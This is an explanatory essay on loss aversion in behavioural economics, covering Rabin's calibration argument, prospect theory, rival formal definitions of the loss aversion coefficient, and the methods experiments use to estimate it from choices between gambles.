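# Loss aversion: what it means, how it is measured, and what it implies for valuing losses of welfare

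## What loss aversion claims, and the ideas needed to discuss it

Loss aversion is the claim that people give a loss more weight in their choices than a gain of the same size. People measure both from a reference point, which is the outcome they treat as neutral. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and economists have since applied it outside the laboratory. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in research on share prices, working hours, voting, trade policy and the value of goods that are not sold in markets.

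A person might turn down a fair coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails, although the toss is worth $5 on average. The same person might refuse to sell their coffee mug for $5, yet would not have paid $3 for it in a shop. Loss aversion offers one explanation for both decisions. On this account, the person gives more weight to the possible $100 loss than to the possible $110 gain. They also now treat owning the mug as normal, so they see selling it as a loss, whereas they would have seen buying it as a gain.

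Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a good thing or avoid a bad one. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up a good thing or put up with a bad one. For the mug, WTP is below $3 and WTA is above $5, so the WTA–WTP gap is more than $2.

Neither decision proves loss aversion by itself. The person might distrust the coin, or might think $5 is a poor price because a nearby shop charges $8. Refused bets also had a respectable older explanation that does not rely on losses.

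### Expected utility and Rabin's argument

In expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The outcomes are levels of total wealth. By the condition that Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, set out before criticising it, someone with wealth W accepts the coin toss only if

½ u(W + 110) + ½ u(W − 100) > u(W)

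where u is the utility of wealth. Most applications add that u is concave, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A person with such a curve is risk averse: they prefer a sure sum to any gamble with the same average payoff, because the dollars they might win matter less to them than the dollars they might lose.

So the theory allows someone to refuse the toss, but the difficulty is how sharply the curve has to bend. If u is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook choice, only someone with less than $1,100 in total wealth would refuse the toss. Someone with $20,000 would risk the $100 for any prize above about $100.50.

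In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that choosing a different concave curve does not help. A person who follows expected utility theory and would refuse the $110/$100 toss at every level of wealth must also refuse every 50-50 bet that risks $1,000, whatever the prize. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) retells the argument with stakes of $11 and $10. Here is one way to do the arithmetic for the $110/$100 toss.

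We can divide the person's wealth into slices of $110. Refusing the toss at the boundary between two slices means that the $110 above the boundary adds no more utility than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the lower slice, so because u is concave, it adds at most 100/110, or 10/11, of that slice's utility. Each slice therefore adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the one below it.

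If the slice just below present wealth has a value of 1, the slices that a prize adds are worth at most 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ and so on, a sum that never exceeds 10, however large the prize. A loss of $1,000 takes away nine slices and part of a tenth. Each slice is worth at least a tenth more than the one above it, so the nine full slices are together worth at least 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸, or about 13.6. The loss therefore outweighs any prize, and this person would decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion dollars.

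Hardly anyone would do that, so the curvature of utility over wealth cannot explain the first refusal. The premise that the person refuses "at every level of wealth" is fairly safe. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that people of very different means refuse such tosses, which makes it likely that any one of them would still refuse after becoming richer. They also report an experiment by Cox and colleagues, who gave 41 German students a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of that sum plus €110 or that sum minus €100. At every level tested, from €3,000 to €110,000, a majority took the sure sum.

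Loss aversion avoids the trap because it measures losses from the person's current position and gives them extra weight. Someone who counts losses double refuses to risk $100 for $110 whether poor or rich, but this doesn't imply that they would refuse a chance to win billions. They will risk $1,000 for any prize above $2,000. Rabin also concluded that loss aversion "provides a direct explanation for modest-scale risk aversion". The idea was two decades old by then. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had already asserted what Rabin later proved, that the asymmetry between gains and losses was far too large for declining risk aversion to explain.

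### Prospect theory

The alternative was prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. It describes behaviour and makes no claim about how people ought to choose. It has three main parts.

A value function replaces utility over total wealth. It assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss from the reference point. Its curve is steeper for losses than for gains, and this difference in steepness is called loss aversion.

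The curve also shows diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit of gain or loss matters less the further it lies from the reference point. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $1,010 and $1,020, and the same is true of losses. As a result, even a loss-averse person can be willing to gamble when every option is a loss. In the 1979 study, 80% of 95 respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

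The last part is probability weighting, which means treating stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The typical participant in the 1992 study valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance of $100 at only $78.

These parts come together in the value of a mixed gamble, one with at least one possible gain and at least one possible loss. For a gain of G with probability p and otherwise a loss of size L, the formula is

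V = w⁺(p) × u(G) − λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(L)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ turn the probabilities of gains and losses into decision weights, and u now gives the value of a change, bending as diminishing sensitivity requires. The person takes the gamble if V is above zero. The number λ is the loss aversion coefficient. At 1, gains and losses weigh the same; above 1 the person is loss averse; below 1 they are gain seeking, which some authors call loss tolerance. (Researchers have defined λ in several ways that do not always agree.)

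If the person facing the coin toss takes probabilities at face value and values every dollar equally, then V = ½ × 110 − λ × ½ × 100, which is negative whenever λ is above 1.1. An observer can therefore infer very little about the size of λ from one refusal. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman put λ at 2.25, raised gains and losses to the power 0.88, and used weighting curves that turn an even chance into about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. With those values, V is roughly −32, on a scale where a certain $110 scores about 63. If λ is 1 and the other values stay the same, V rises to just above zero, so the refusal in this example is due entirely to λ.

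Researchers can estimate λ only from mixed gambles, which have both gains and losses as possible outcomes. Brown and colleagues note that when every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies them all equally and cancels out of the comparison.

Probability weighting could in principle explain why someone refuses the toss, without any reference point. A person who treats an even chance of winning as anything less than 10/21, about 0.476, will refuse it even if every extra dollar is worth the same to them. This explanation has its own problems, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general theories beyond expected utility. But the question is partly empirical, and Bleichrodt and colleagues tested it on 77 students in Rotterdam.

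Of these students, 88% refused a coin toss to win €11 or lose €10. The researchers had measured the probability that each student treated as if it were a half, which averaged 0.63. They then offered each student the same bet with the chance of winning raised to that student's probability, which gave it an expected value of about €3.20 for the average student. If probability weighting over total wealth had caused the refusals, the students should have accepted the new bet, but 74% still refused.

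Their direct test of the reference point gave a more modest result. In one version, students would receive an extra €11 and chose between keeping it and taking a gamble to win €11 or lose €10. In the other, they would receive an extra €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a gamble for €21 or nothing. Both versions offered the same final sums, €11 for certain or a gamble between €22 and €1. The share choosing the safe option fell from 78% to 62% when no outcome appeared as a loss. A theory in which people care only about their total wealth cannot explain that drop. Most students still chose the safe option in the second version, which the researchers attributed to pessimism about the chances of winning, so the reference point is not the only reason people play safe.

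Some defenders of expected utility replied to Rabin by letting utility depend on income, meaning the change in wealth, instead of on wealth itself. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard this as reference dependence under another name. That seems right: a curve that starts afresh from a person's present position has a reference point, whatever one calls the theory. (Reference dependence is the broader idea, valuing outcomes by their distance from a reference point whether or not losses weigh more.)

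### From gambles to ownership

Some of these ideas are older than prospect theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues find an early version of loss aversion in work by Robertson in 1915, and count the economist Harry Markowitz, in 1952, among the first to propose reference dependence. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper combined these ideas into a testable theory. It dealt with risky choices, and its evidence came from students and university staff answering hypothetical questions.

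The economist Richard Thaler applied the idea to ownership in *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice* (1980), the article in which he first laid out a vision for bringing psychology into economics, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017). He used the name "endowment effect" for the finding that people value an item more when they own it than when they do not. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) illustrates the effect with an economist whose old wines had risen greatly in price, and who would neither sell a bottle at the going rate nor buy another. The paper explains this pattern by loss aversion, meaning that a person loses more by giving up an object than they would gain by acquiring it. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested for the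 effect in experiments with coffee mugs.

Tversky and Kahneman (1991) set out the formal theory for such cases in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*. In their model, which involves no gambles, a consumer ranks bundles of goods relative to a reference point, and losses and disadvantages count for more than gains and advantages. The ranking can therefore reverse when the reference point moves. For example, the same person might keep a mug when offered chocolate for it, but keep the chocolate if they had started with that. The model gives one possible reason for status quo bias, the tendency to keep the present state or the default, though habit or the bother of switching could also produce it.

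The 1992 paper returned to gambles. It allowed separate probability weights for gains and losses, and reported a median λ of 2.25 among 25 graduate students. That number made loss aversion easy to use, and Brown and colleagues observe that many analyses still cite it as the typical degree of loss aversion.

### Choice, feeling and error

Writers on loss aversion often confuse three claims: that people give losses more weight than equal gains when they choose, that losses feel worse than equal gains feel good, and that people are mistaken to give losses more weight. Any of these could be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

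Brown and colleagues define loss aversion as a feature of how people make decisions, and λ measures only that. Refused bets, market behaviour, and buying and selling prices are all evidence about it if researchers can rule out other reasons for the same behaviour.

Whether losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases is a separate question from how people weigh losses and gains when they choose. The two are easy to confuse because Tversky and Kahneman's phrase that losses "loom larger than gains" fits both what people have in mind while deciding and what they experience afterwards. Choices alone cannot show how people feel afterwards, since the person in the example might refuse the toss out of a general rule against gambling, or might dread a loss that turns out to be only a mild annoyance. Researchers have to measure feelings about gains and losses of equal size.

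Calling loss aversion an error also requires a standard of correct choice. Popular accounts that call it a cognitive bias take that standard for granted. One candidate is expected utility over total wealth, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979 as the generally accepted model of rational choice. By that standard, an ordinarily well-off person who refuses the toss makes a mistake, and someone who refused a hundred such tosses over a lifetime would give up $500 on average. But if losing hurts more than an equal gain pleases, that person may have had good reason to refuse.

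The difference matters when someone has to put a price on what people lose. Suppose a public project will destroy the mug. If its owner turned down $5 because losing the mug would make them worse off by more than that, $5 is too little compensation. If they turned down the money because they overestimated how much they would miss the mug, the right amount could be less than $3.

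## The competing formal definitions

An estimate of λ is hard to interpret without knowing which losses and gains it compares. Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 2.25 is the value of losing $1 divided by the value of gaining $1. Other researchers have divided the value function's slope for losses by its slope for gains. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) lists six earlier studies with estimates from 1.43 to 4.8, and describes the estimates as hard to compare because the studies used different definitions and some gave medians while others gave means.

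The formula for a mixed gamble kept λ outside the value function. To compare the definitions, we now use U for the whole value function, including any extra weight on losses. U(x) is the value of gaining x, U(−x) is the (negative) value of losing x, and U(0) is zero. The slope U′ is the value that one more dollar adds at a given point.

### Five conditions on one curve

Zank (2007), in *On the Paradigm of Loss Aversion*, traces two ideas to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper: people dislike even bets to win or lose the same sum, and they dislike them more as the sum grows. The usual "1979 definition" takes up the dislike itself:

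−U(−x) > U(x) for every x above 0

Under one definition, a person is loss averse if losing any amount takes away more value than gaining the same amount adds. The corresponding coefficient of loss aversion is −U(−x)/U(x), where U(x) is the value of gaining x and U(−x) is the value of losing it. This ratio can vary with x, so researchers take its mean or median over several amounts.

Wakker and Tversky (1993) built their definition on the growing dislike, which makes it a condition on slopes at equal distances from the reference point:

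U′(−x) ≥ U′(x) for every x above 0

Going from a $50 loss to a $51 loss must matter at least as much as going from a $50 gain to a $51 gain.

Bowman, Minehart and Rabin (1999) dropped the restriction to equal distances:

U′(−x) ≥ U′(y) for every x and y above 0

Under one definition, the value function must be at least as steep at every loss as it is at any gain, so the thousandth dollar of a loss must matter at least as much as the first dollar of a gain.

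Neilson (2002) compared average slopes, meaning the value per dollar of a whole loss or gain:

U(−x)/(−x) ≥ U(y)/y for every x and y above 0

*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) explains this condition in terms of bets. If we ignore probability weighting, a person who meets the condition never strictly prefers a fair bet to doing nothing, however lopsided the bet. For example, they would not strictly prefer a bet with a 10% chance of winning $90 and a 90% chance of losing $10.

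Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, looked only at the reference point. Their coefficient is

λ = (slope of U just below 0) ÷ (slope of U just above 0)

A value above 1 means that the curve has a kink at the reference point and is steeper on the loss side. Abdellaoui and colleagues call this definition local and the other four global, because those four require searching along the whole curve.

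Bowman and colleagues' condition is the strictest. It requires every loss slope to be at least as steep as every gain slope, so it implies both Wakker and Tversky's condition, which compares slopes at equal distances from zero, and Neilson's, which compares average slopes. Each of these implies the 1979 condition, apart from ties. Wakker and Tversky's does so because the value of a loss or gain is the sum of the slopes between zero and that amount, so steeper loss slopes at equal distances make the loss weigh more. Setting y equal to x in Neilson's condition gives the 1979 comparison directly.

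Neither Wakker and Tversky's condition nor Neilson's implies the other. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function, the best-known loss-averse curve in the literature, meets Wakker and Tversky's condition because its loss slope is 2.25 times its gain slope at every distance from the reference point. But diminishing sensitivity means that larger losses reduce value by less per dollar. On this function, a $1,000 loss reduces value by about 0.98 per dollar, while a $1 gain adds 1 per dollar. The function therefore fails two of the five definitions: Neilson's, and Bowman and colleagues', which implies Neilson's.

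For the opposite case, suppose that no stake exceeds $20 and each dollar gained adds 1 unit of value. Each of the first 10 dollars lost subtracts 3 units, and each of the next 10 subtracts only 0.5. The average reduction in value never falls below 1.75 units per dollar lost, so Neilson's condition holds. At a gain or loss of $15, however, the loss slope is 0.5 and the gain slope is 1, so Wakker and Tversky's condition fails.

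Each global condition implies that the curve is at least as steep just below the reference point as just above it, provided both slopes are finite. But a kink at the reference point implies none of the global conditions. Suppose someone values each dollar gained at 1, and a loss of x dollars lowers value by 100 × (1 − e^(−x/50)). The slope at zero is 2 for losses and 1 for gains, so Köbberling and Wakker's λ is 2. However, no loss lowers value by more than 100. If this person weights outcomes by their stated probabilities, they refuse 50-50 bets to win or lose the same amount when that amount is less than about $80, and accept them when it is more.

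### The same answers under five definitions

Abdellaoui and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters by interviewing 48 economics students in Cachan, near Paris, about hypothetical gains and losses. The losses went up to 100,000 French francs (about €16,000), while the students' monthly income was about 8,000 francs. For each measurement, the researchers offered a series of choices between two options, adjusting one amount or probability until the student found the two equally good.

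Their method has four steps and assumes no particular formula for the value function or the probability weights:

1. They found the probability that each student treated as one half. To do this for losses, they first constructed three losses at equal steps of value. They then looked for the probability at which a gamble between the two outer losses was as bad as the middle loss for certain. They did the same for gains. The median was 0.59 for losses and 0.60 for gains.
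2. They set the value of losing 100,000 francs at −1. The student then named, through choices, the sure loss that was as bad as a gamble between losing 100,000 francs and losing nothing, at the probability found in step 1. That sure loss has a value of −0.5. More halving of this kind gave the rest of the loss curve.
3. They linked losses to gains. Starting from a sure loss worth −0.25, they found the larger loss that was equally bad when it came with a 50% chance. Next they found the gain that would make the student indifferent between doing nothing and an even bet on that gain or that larger loss. Finally they found the sure gain that was as good as a 50% chance of the gain in the bet. This sure gain is worth +0.25, because the unknown decision weights cancel along the way.
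4. They used the halving method again to map the gain curve.

The typical gain had to be almost twice as large as a loss to have the same value with the opposite sign. The researchers then applied all five definitions to the curves:

| Definition | Coefficient | Loss averse (of 48) | Gain seeking | Median coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | Value of a loss ÷ value of an equal gain | 39 | 8 | 1.69 |
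| Neilson | Lowest average loss slope ÷ highest average gain slope | 15 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Wakker and Tversky | Loss slope ÷ gain slope at the same distance | 30 | 6 | 1.48 |
| Bowman and colleagues | Lowest loss slope ÷ highest gain slope | 13 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Köbberling and Wakker | Slopes on either side of the reference point | 35 | 12 | 2.54 |

These counts make some allowance for mistaken answers. Without it, the number of loss-averse students falls to 31 under the 1979 definition, 16 under Wakker and Tversky's and 6 under Bowman and colleagues'.

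Bowman and colleagues' coefficient compares the shallowest part of the loss curve with the steepest part of the gain curve, so diminishing sensitivity alone can push it below 1. Its median of 0.43 therefore doesn't indicate strong gain seeking. Only one student was gain seeking by that definition, and 34 were neither loss averse nor gain seeking. Neilson's definition left 31 students unclassified, Wakker and Tversky's left 12, and the 1979 definition left one. The kink definition can always classify everyone.

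The definitions can also give conflicting results for the same person. One student's median coefficient was 2.34 under the 1979 definition and 0.37 at the kink, so the student was clearly loss averse by the first measure and clearly gain seeking by the second. Another student's coefficients were 2.53 and 56. The 56 probably reflects the difficulty of measuring a kink more than a strong aversion to small losses. The researchers estimated each student's kink from a gain and a loss worth 1.5% of the value of losing 100,000 francs, and with amounts that small, a slight error in one answer can change the ratio greatly.

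One of the study's consistency checks also failed. The researchers paired gains and losses that their method had found to be equal in value, and asked participants what chance of winning would make each pair an acceptable bet. Prospect theory implies the same answer for every pair, but the median answers ranged from 0.52 for the smallest pair to 0.64 for the largest. The measured curves are therefore approximate, but this can't explain why five definitions give such different results when applied to the same curves.

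### Dollars, cents and the power function

Most researchers assume a formula for the value function instead of mapping it point by point. Tversky and Kahneman's formula is U(x) = x^α for gains and U(−x) = −λx^β for losses. If the powers α and β differ, λ depends on the currency unit.

Suppose that α is 0.8, β is 0.9 and λ is 2, with all amounts in dollars. Now someone records the same amounts in cents. A sum of x dollars is c = 100x cents, so the value of a gain becomes c^0.8 ÷ 100^0.8, and the cost of a loss becomes 2c^0.9 ÷ 100^0.9. Multiplying both by 100^0.8 puts the gain side back into its standard form and changes no choice. The value of a gain is then c^0.8 and the cost of a loss is

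2 × 100^(−0.1) × c^0.9 ≈ 1.26 × c^0.9

So λ has fallen from 2 to about 1.26, although the person would make the same decisions. If amounts were measured in thousands of dollars, λ would be about 3.99.

The reason is that λ in this formula is the weight of a one-unit loss divided by the weight of a one-unit gain. For this person the ratio at x dollars is 2x^0.1, which is 1.26 for a cent, 2 for a dollar and 3.99 for $1,000. Replacing each old unit with k new ones multiplies λ by k^(α − β). When the powers are equal, that factor is 1, and a loss of any size weighs λ times as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's two powers were equal, so their λ of 2.25 would be the same in cents.

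Unequal powers also make the formula unsuitable for measuring a kink. As x shrinks towards zero, 2x^0.1 shrinks towards zero as well, and the person looks extremely gain seeking at the reference point. Yet if they take probabilities at face value, they will refuse any even bet for more than a tenth of a cent. Köbberling and Wakker's index does not depend on the unit of payment, but it needs a curve with a definite slope on each side of zero. They proposed an exponential one:

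U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α for gains, and U(−x) = −λ(1 − e^(−βx))/β for losses

At the reference point, the slope is 1 for gains and λ for losses, whatever the values of α and β. Measuring money in cents instead of dollars changes α and β but not λ.

Researchers who prefer the power function can require the powers for gains and losses to be equal. Abdellaoui and colleagues' results suggest that this works better for groups than for individuals. The powers that best fitted their median data were 0.75 for gains and 0.74 for losses, but across students the correlation between the two powers was only 0.39. When the team gave each student the same power for losses as for gains, they misclassified 16 of the 48 students under the 1979 definition and 18 under the kink definition.

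### A property of the curve or of choices

All five conditions concern the value function, which nobody can observe directly. Schmidt and Zank (2005) argued for defining loss aversion by what people choose. In the version that Zank developed in 2007, a person shows "absolute" loss aversion if they would rather do nothing than take any gamble with equal chances of winning and losing the same sum. This must hold for every sum x and for every probability p up to one half, with nothing happening the rest of the time. Under prospect theory, the definition amounts to

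[w⁻(p)/w⁺(p)] × [−U(−x)/U(x)] > 1

The right-hand ratio is the coefficient from the 1979 definition. The left-hand ratio compares the weight a person gives to a chance of losing with the weight they give to the same chance of winning. In the original prospect theory, the left-hand ratio was always 1, so refusing even bets was equivalent to having a value function that weighs losses more. The 1992 version allows different weights for gains and losses, so either can occur without the other.

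Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, give the example of someone who treats a 50% chance of winning as 0.5 but a 50% chance of losing as only 0.4. Their value function is straight on each side of zero, with λ at 1.25. For an even bet of $100, the gain contributes 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the loss takes away 1.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 50, so the person is indifferent. If λ is 1.2 instead, the loss takes away only 48 and they accept the bet. Their behaviour is then gain seeking, even though their value function is steeper for losses by all five definitions.

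By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 50% chance gets slightly more weight when it applies to a loss than to a gain, so someone with a λ of exactly 1 would still refuse a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount. Combining those weights with their estimate of λ gives a behavioural coefficient of about 2.4.

Zank argues that both ratios belong in the definition. Prospect theory has separate weights for gains and losses only because people may treat a probability differently when it belongs to a loss, and Zank considers this as much a reaction to losses as a steeper value function. In a 2000 experiment by Abdellaoui, people gave more weight to chances of losing than to chances of winning, which Zank roughly estimates would multiply the usual coefficient by 1.29. But the 2007 study by Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of weights, and Zank presents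 the greater weighting of losses as a hypothesis. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon report that the weights for an even chance are usually close on average but vary a good deal between people. An even bet is therefore a reasonable rough test of loss aversion in a group, but a poor test of it in a particular person.

Zank's definition is hard to satisfy because it requires the person to refuse the gamble at every probability. With the 1992 weighting formula, the weight on a loss shrinks faster than the weight on a gain as both become very unlikely. By the 1992 estimates, the person should accept the gamble once the chances of winning and losing are each below roughly 1 in 25,000. Zank takes this as a reason to doubt the weighting formula. It could equally be a reason to apply the definition only to probabilities that experiments have covered.

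Zank's second definition, "marginal" loss aversion, requires the dislike of such gambles to grow when the stakes rise, and also when the chances of winning and losing increase equally. Brooks and Zank (2005) tested the requirement about stakes, with the chances of winning and losing each set at a third or a quarter. More than half of their participants became more averse as the stakes rose, and about a quarter became less averse.

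The better approach depends on what someone wants to predict. For bets, it is the combined coefficient, which determines whether a person accepts. But selling a mug at a known price involves no probabilities, so only the value function matters. A researcher who wants to apply a result from gambles to ownership therefore needs to separate the two ratios first. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon similarly point out that when people in experiments accept even bets for small sums, this rules out loss aversion in Zank's sense but not a steeper value function for losses.

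### The reference point or the whole curve

Vaidanis and Kountouris compare the definitions by asking what chance of winning a person demands before taking a bet. If a loss of a given size weighs R times as much as an equal gain, the person demands a chance of at least R/(1 + R), ignoring probability weighting. When R is 2, they need two chances in three. This measure and a direct comparison of values always give the same answer about whether someone refuses a fair bet.

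Two tests of whether loss aversion grows with the stakes can disagree. The first measures how much value a person would lose by taking an even bet. That amount grows with the stakes whenever the value curve is steeper for losses than for gains at equal distances from the reference point, as Wakker and Tversky's definition requires. The second checks whether the person demands a better chance of winning as the stakes rise. Vaidanis and Kountouris show that the second test is stricter for a curve with a kink. If the demanded chance rises with the stakes, the loss of value grows too, but the loss of value can grow without a rise in the demanded chance.

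Their counterexample is a curve on which a gain of x is worth (1 − e^(−0.5x))/0.5 and a loss of x reduces value by (1 − e^(−2.5x))/2.5 + 1.5x. No gain slope is above 1 and no loss slope is below 1.5, so the curve passes all five tests. Someone with this curve demands a 71.4% chance of winning for very small bets. The required chance falls to 70.0% at a stake of 0.6 units, then rises to 72.9% at 2 units. The dip is small, but it occurs on a curve that meets even the strictest definition. For lopsided bets, no curve with the usual S shape (flattening out in both directions) passes the stricter test for every combination of stakes. Someone who accepts worse odds as the stakes rise may therefore be showing diminishing sensitivity to losses rather than a weaker aversion to them.

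Diminishing sensitivity also counts against the two strictest global definitions. If each further dollar of loss matters less than the last, approaching zero, then a large enough loss reduces value by less per dollar than a small gain adds. For this reason, the power function and Köbberling and Wakker's exponential curve both fail the conditions set by Neilson and by Bowman and colleagues. Those conditions can help a theorist who needs a guarantee about every possible bet, but they are too demanding as a test of whether people are loss averse, a view Abdellaoui and colleagues share.

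The more serious choice is between defining loss aversion by the kink at the reference point and defining it by comparing equal losses and gains. Köbberling and Wakker favour the kink because it separates three parts of risk attitude: the curvature of the value function, probability weighting and loss aversion. The ratio of a loss's value to an equal gain's value mixes loss aversion with curvature when it is measured away from the reference point. If a person's sensitivity fades faster for gains than for losses, the ratio rises with the amount at stake even though the kink stays the same. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon call the kink the most satisfactory definition.

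Nobody can offer a bet for an infinitely small sum, so researchers estimate the kink from amounts some distance from zero. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon measured five equal steps of value on each side of zero and used the first step. Abdellaoui and colleagues had used a much smaller one. In Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's data from 242 students in Rotterdam, the two definitions nearly agreed. With known probabilities and small stakes, the median was 1.25 under the 1979 definition and 1.24 at the kink; with stakes 200 times as large, the medians were 1.46 and 1.35. Using larger amounts probably made the estimates steadier, but it also let some of the curve's bend affect a measure meant to exclude it. The estimate also depends on the method. *Olivier L'Haridon*, a seminar notice from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, describes an experiment that measured the kink with a scoring rule, a payment scheme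 normally used to elicit people's beliefs. After correcting for decision weights, the experiment found a median of 1, which means no loss aversion.

We can also infer little about large losses from the kink. To know how heavily someone weighs the loss of a month's pay, we need to compare the value of that loss with the value of an equal gain, whether the difference comes from the kink or from the bend of the curve. The 1979 coefficient measures this directly, as long as the researcher states the amount. In Abdellaoui and colleagues' data, its median fell from 1.97 for the smallest amounts to 1.69 for the largest. Applying a λ from €10 bets to the loss of a house therefore requires assuming that the value function bends in the same way for gains and losses up to the price of a house.

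## Estimating loss aversion from choices between gambles

Researchers can measure λ only with mixed gambles, since λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss and plays no part when every outcome is a gain. If a person is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble that wins G with probability p and otherwise loses L, then

λ = [w⁺(p) × u(G)] ÷ [w⁻(1 − p) × u(L)]

The researcher knows G, L and p, but not the curve u or the two decision weights. The researcher has to estimate these from the person's other choices, including choices with only gains or only losses, or make an assumption about them.

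### How assumptions change the answer

Suppose a person is indifferent between doing nothing and an even bet to win $20 or lose $10. Researchers could turn that one answer into several values of λ:

| Assumptions | Calculation | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight value function, equal weights | 20 ÷ 10 | 2 |
| Power of 0.88, equal weights | 20^0.88 ÷ 10^0.88 | 1.84 |
| Power of 0.88, weights of 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss | 1.84 × 0.42 ÷ 0.45 | 1.72 |
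| Power of 0.7, equal weights | 20^0.7 ÷ 10^0.7 | 1.62 |

A bent curve lowers the estimate of λ because it explains part of the person's caution. With a power of 0.88, winning $20 is worth only 1.84 times as much as winning $10, so a smaller λ is enough for a $10 loss to cancel out a $20 win. The estimate is also lower if the person gives more decision weight to a 50% chance of losing than to a 50% chance of winning, because that difference explains some of the caution too.

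The powers and weights in the second and third rows come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992). The power of 0.7 is closer to the current average. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of curvature and probability weighting from 166 papers, and its averages correspond to powers of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. It also found that the weighting curve had the same average height for gains and losses, which gives little support to the adjustment in the third row.

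All four sets of assumptions imply that the person is also indifferent to a 50–50 bet to win $200 or lose $100, so the choice among them hardly matters for bets like these. Errors arise when someone combines λ from one study with the curve from another. A λ of 1.72 with a straight value function and equal weights implies that this person would readily risk $11 to win $20, although they are only just willing to risk $10.

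Such mismatches are easy to make because studies use different curves. Of the 522 estimates that Brown and colleagues classified, 302 were calculated with a power function, 73 with a straight line, and 46 came from papers that did not report which curve they used.

### Finding the point of indifference

Researchers can ask people directly what loss would make a bet just acceptable, or narrow down the amount through a series of choices. Many prefer to use choices because earlier research suggests that they give more reliable answers.

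The most familiar tool is a list of 50-50 bets with a fixed gain and a rising loss. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, describe a list from a study by Mrkva and colleagues in which participants could win €6 or lose €2, then €3, and so on up to €7. Someone who accepts the first two bets and refuses the rest must be indifferent at a loss between €3 and €4. If their value function is linear for gains and for losses, their λ is between 1.5 and 2. Mrkva and colleagues divided the gain by the smallest loss the participant refused, which gives 1.5, the bottom of that range.

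Lists are quick, but many people do not answer them consistently. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) used two lists and averaged the λ from each. In one list, 27.5% of participants switched between accepting and refusing more than once; in the other, 28.8% did. The researchers dropped anyone who lacked a single sensible switching point in both lists, so the estimates describe only the more consistent participants.

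Careless answers can also raise the average. Zeif and Yechiam discuss a list with a gain of $100 and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Refusing every bet gives a λ of 10, and each acceptance lowers it, to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. If participants switch at random and each result is equally likely, their average λ is 3.4. The list contains no loss larger than the gain, so the possible values extend much further above 1 than below it.

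A different approach uses three linked questions, and it avoids any assumption about the decision weights. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, developed it as a simpler way to connect gains with losses than the four-step method from 2007. For the person in the example, it could go like this:

1. The researcher picks a gain of $20 and finds the loss that makes an even bet just acceptable, which is $10.
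2. The researcher finds the sure gain that is as good as a 50% chance of $20. Say it is $8.
3. The researcher finds the sure loss that is as bad as a 50% chance of losing $10. Say it is $4.50.

In the first question, the chance of winning $20 and the chance of losing $10 cancel out. The chance of winning $20 is worth as much as a sure gain of $8, and the chance of losing $10 is as bad as a sure loss of $4.50, so the $8 gain and the $4.50 loss also cancel out. If the value function is roughly straight over such small amounts, λ is 8 ÷ 4.50, or about 1.8. This estimate doesn't depend on the decision weights, because each question about a sure amount uses the same weight as the bet.

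However, any mistake in the first answer carries over into the third question. The 2013 study also used a gain of €2,000, and its 75 students made only hypothetical choices because the researchers judged that they couldn't recruit people who would risk losing that much. Health researchers have since adopted the three questions. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* used them to calculate λ separately for adults answering from an adult's perspective and for adults answering from a child's.

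### Adaptive questions and fitted models

Adaptive methods choose each question based on the previous answers. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE). The program starts by treating all values of λ between 0.1 and 4.5 as equally likely, along with a range of curvatures. It then offers the choice that should narrow those possibilities most, updates the probabilities after the answer, and repeats.

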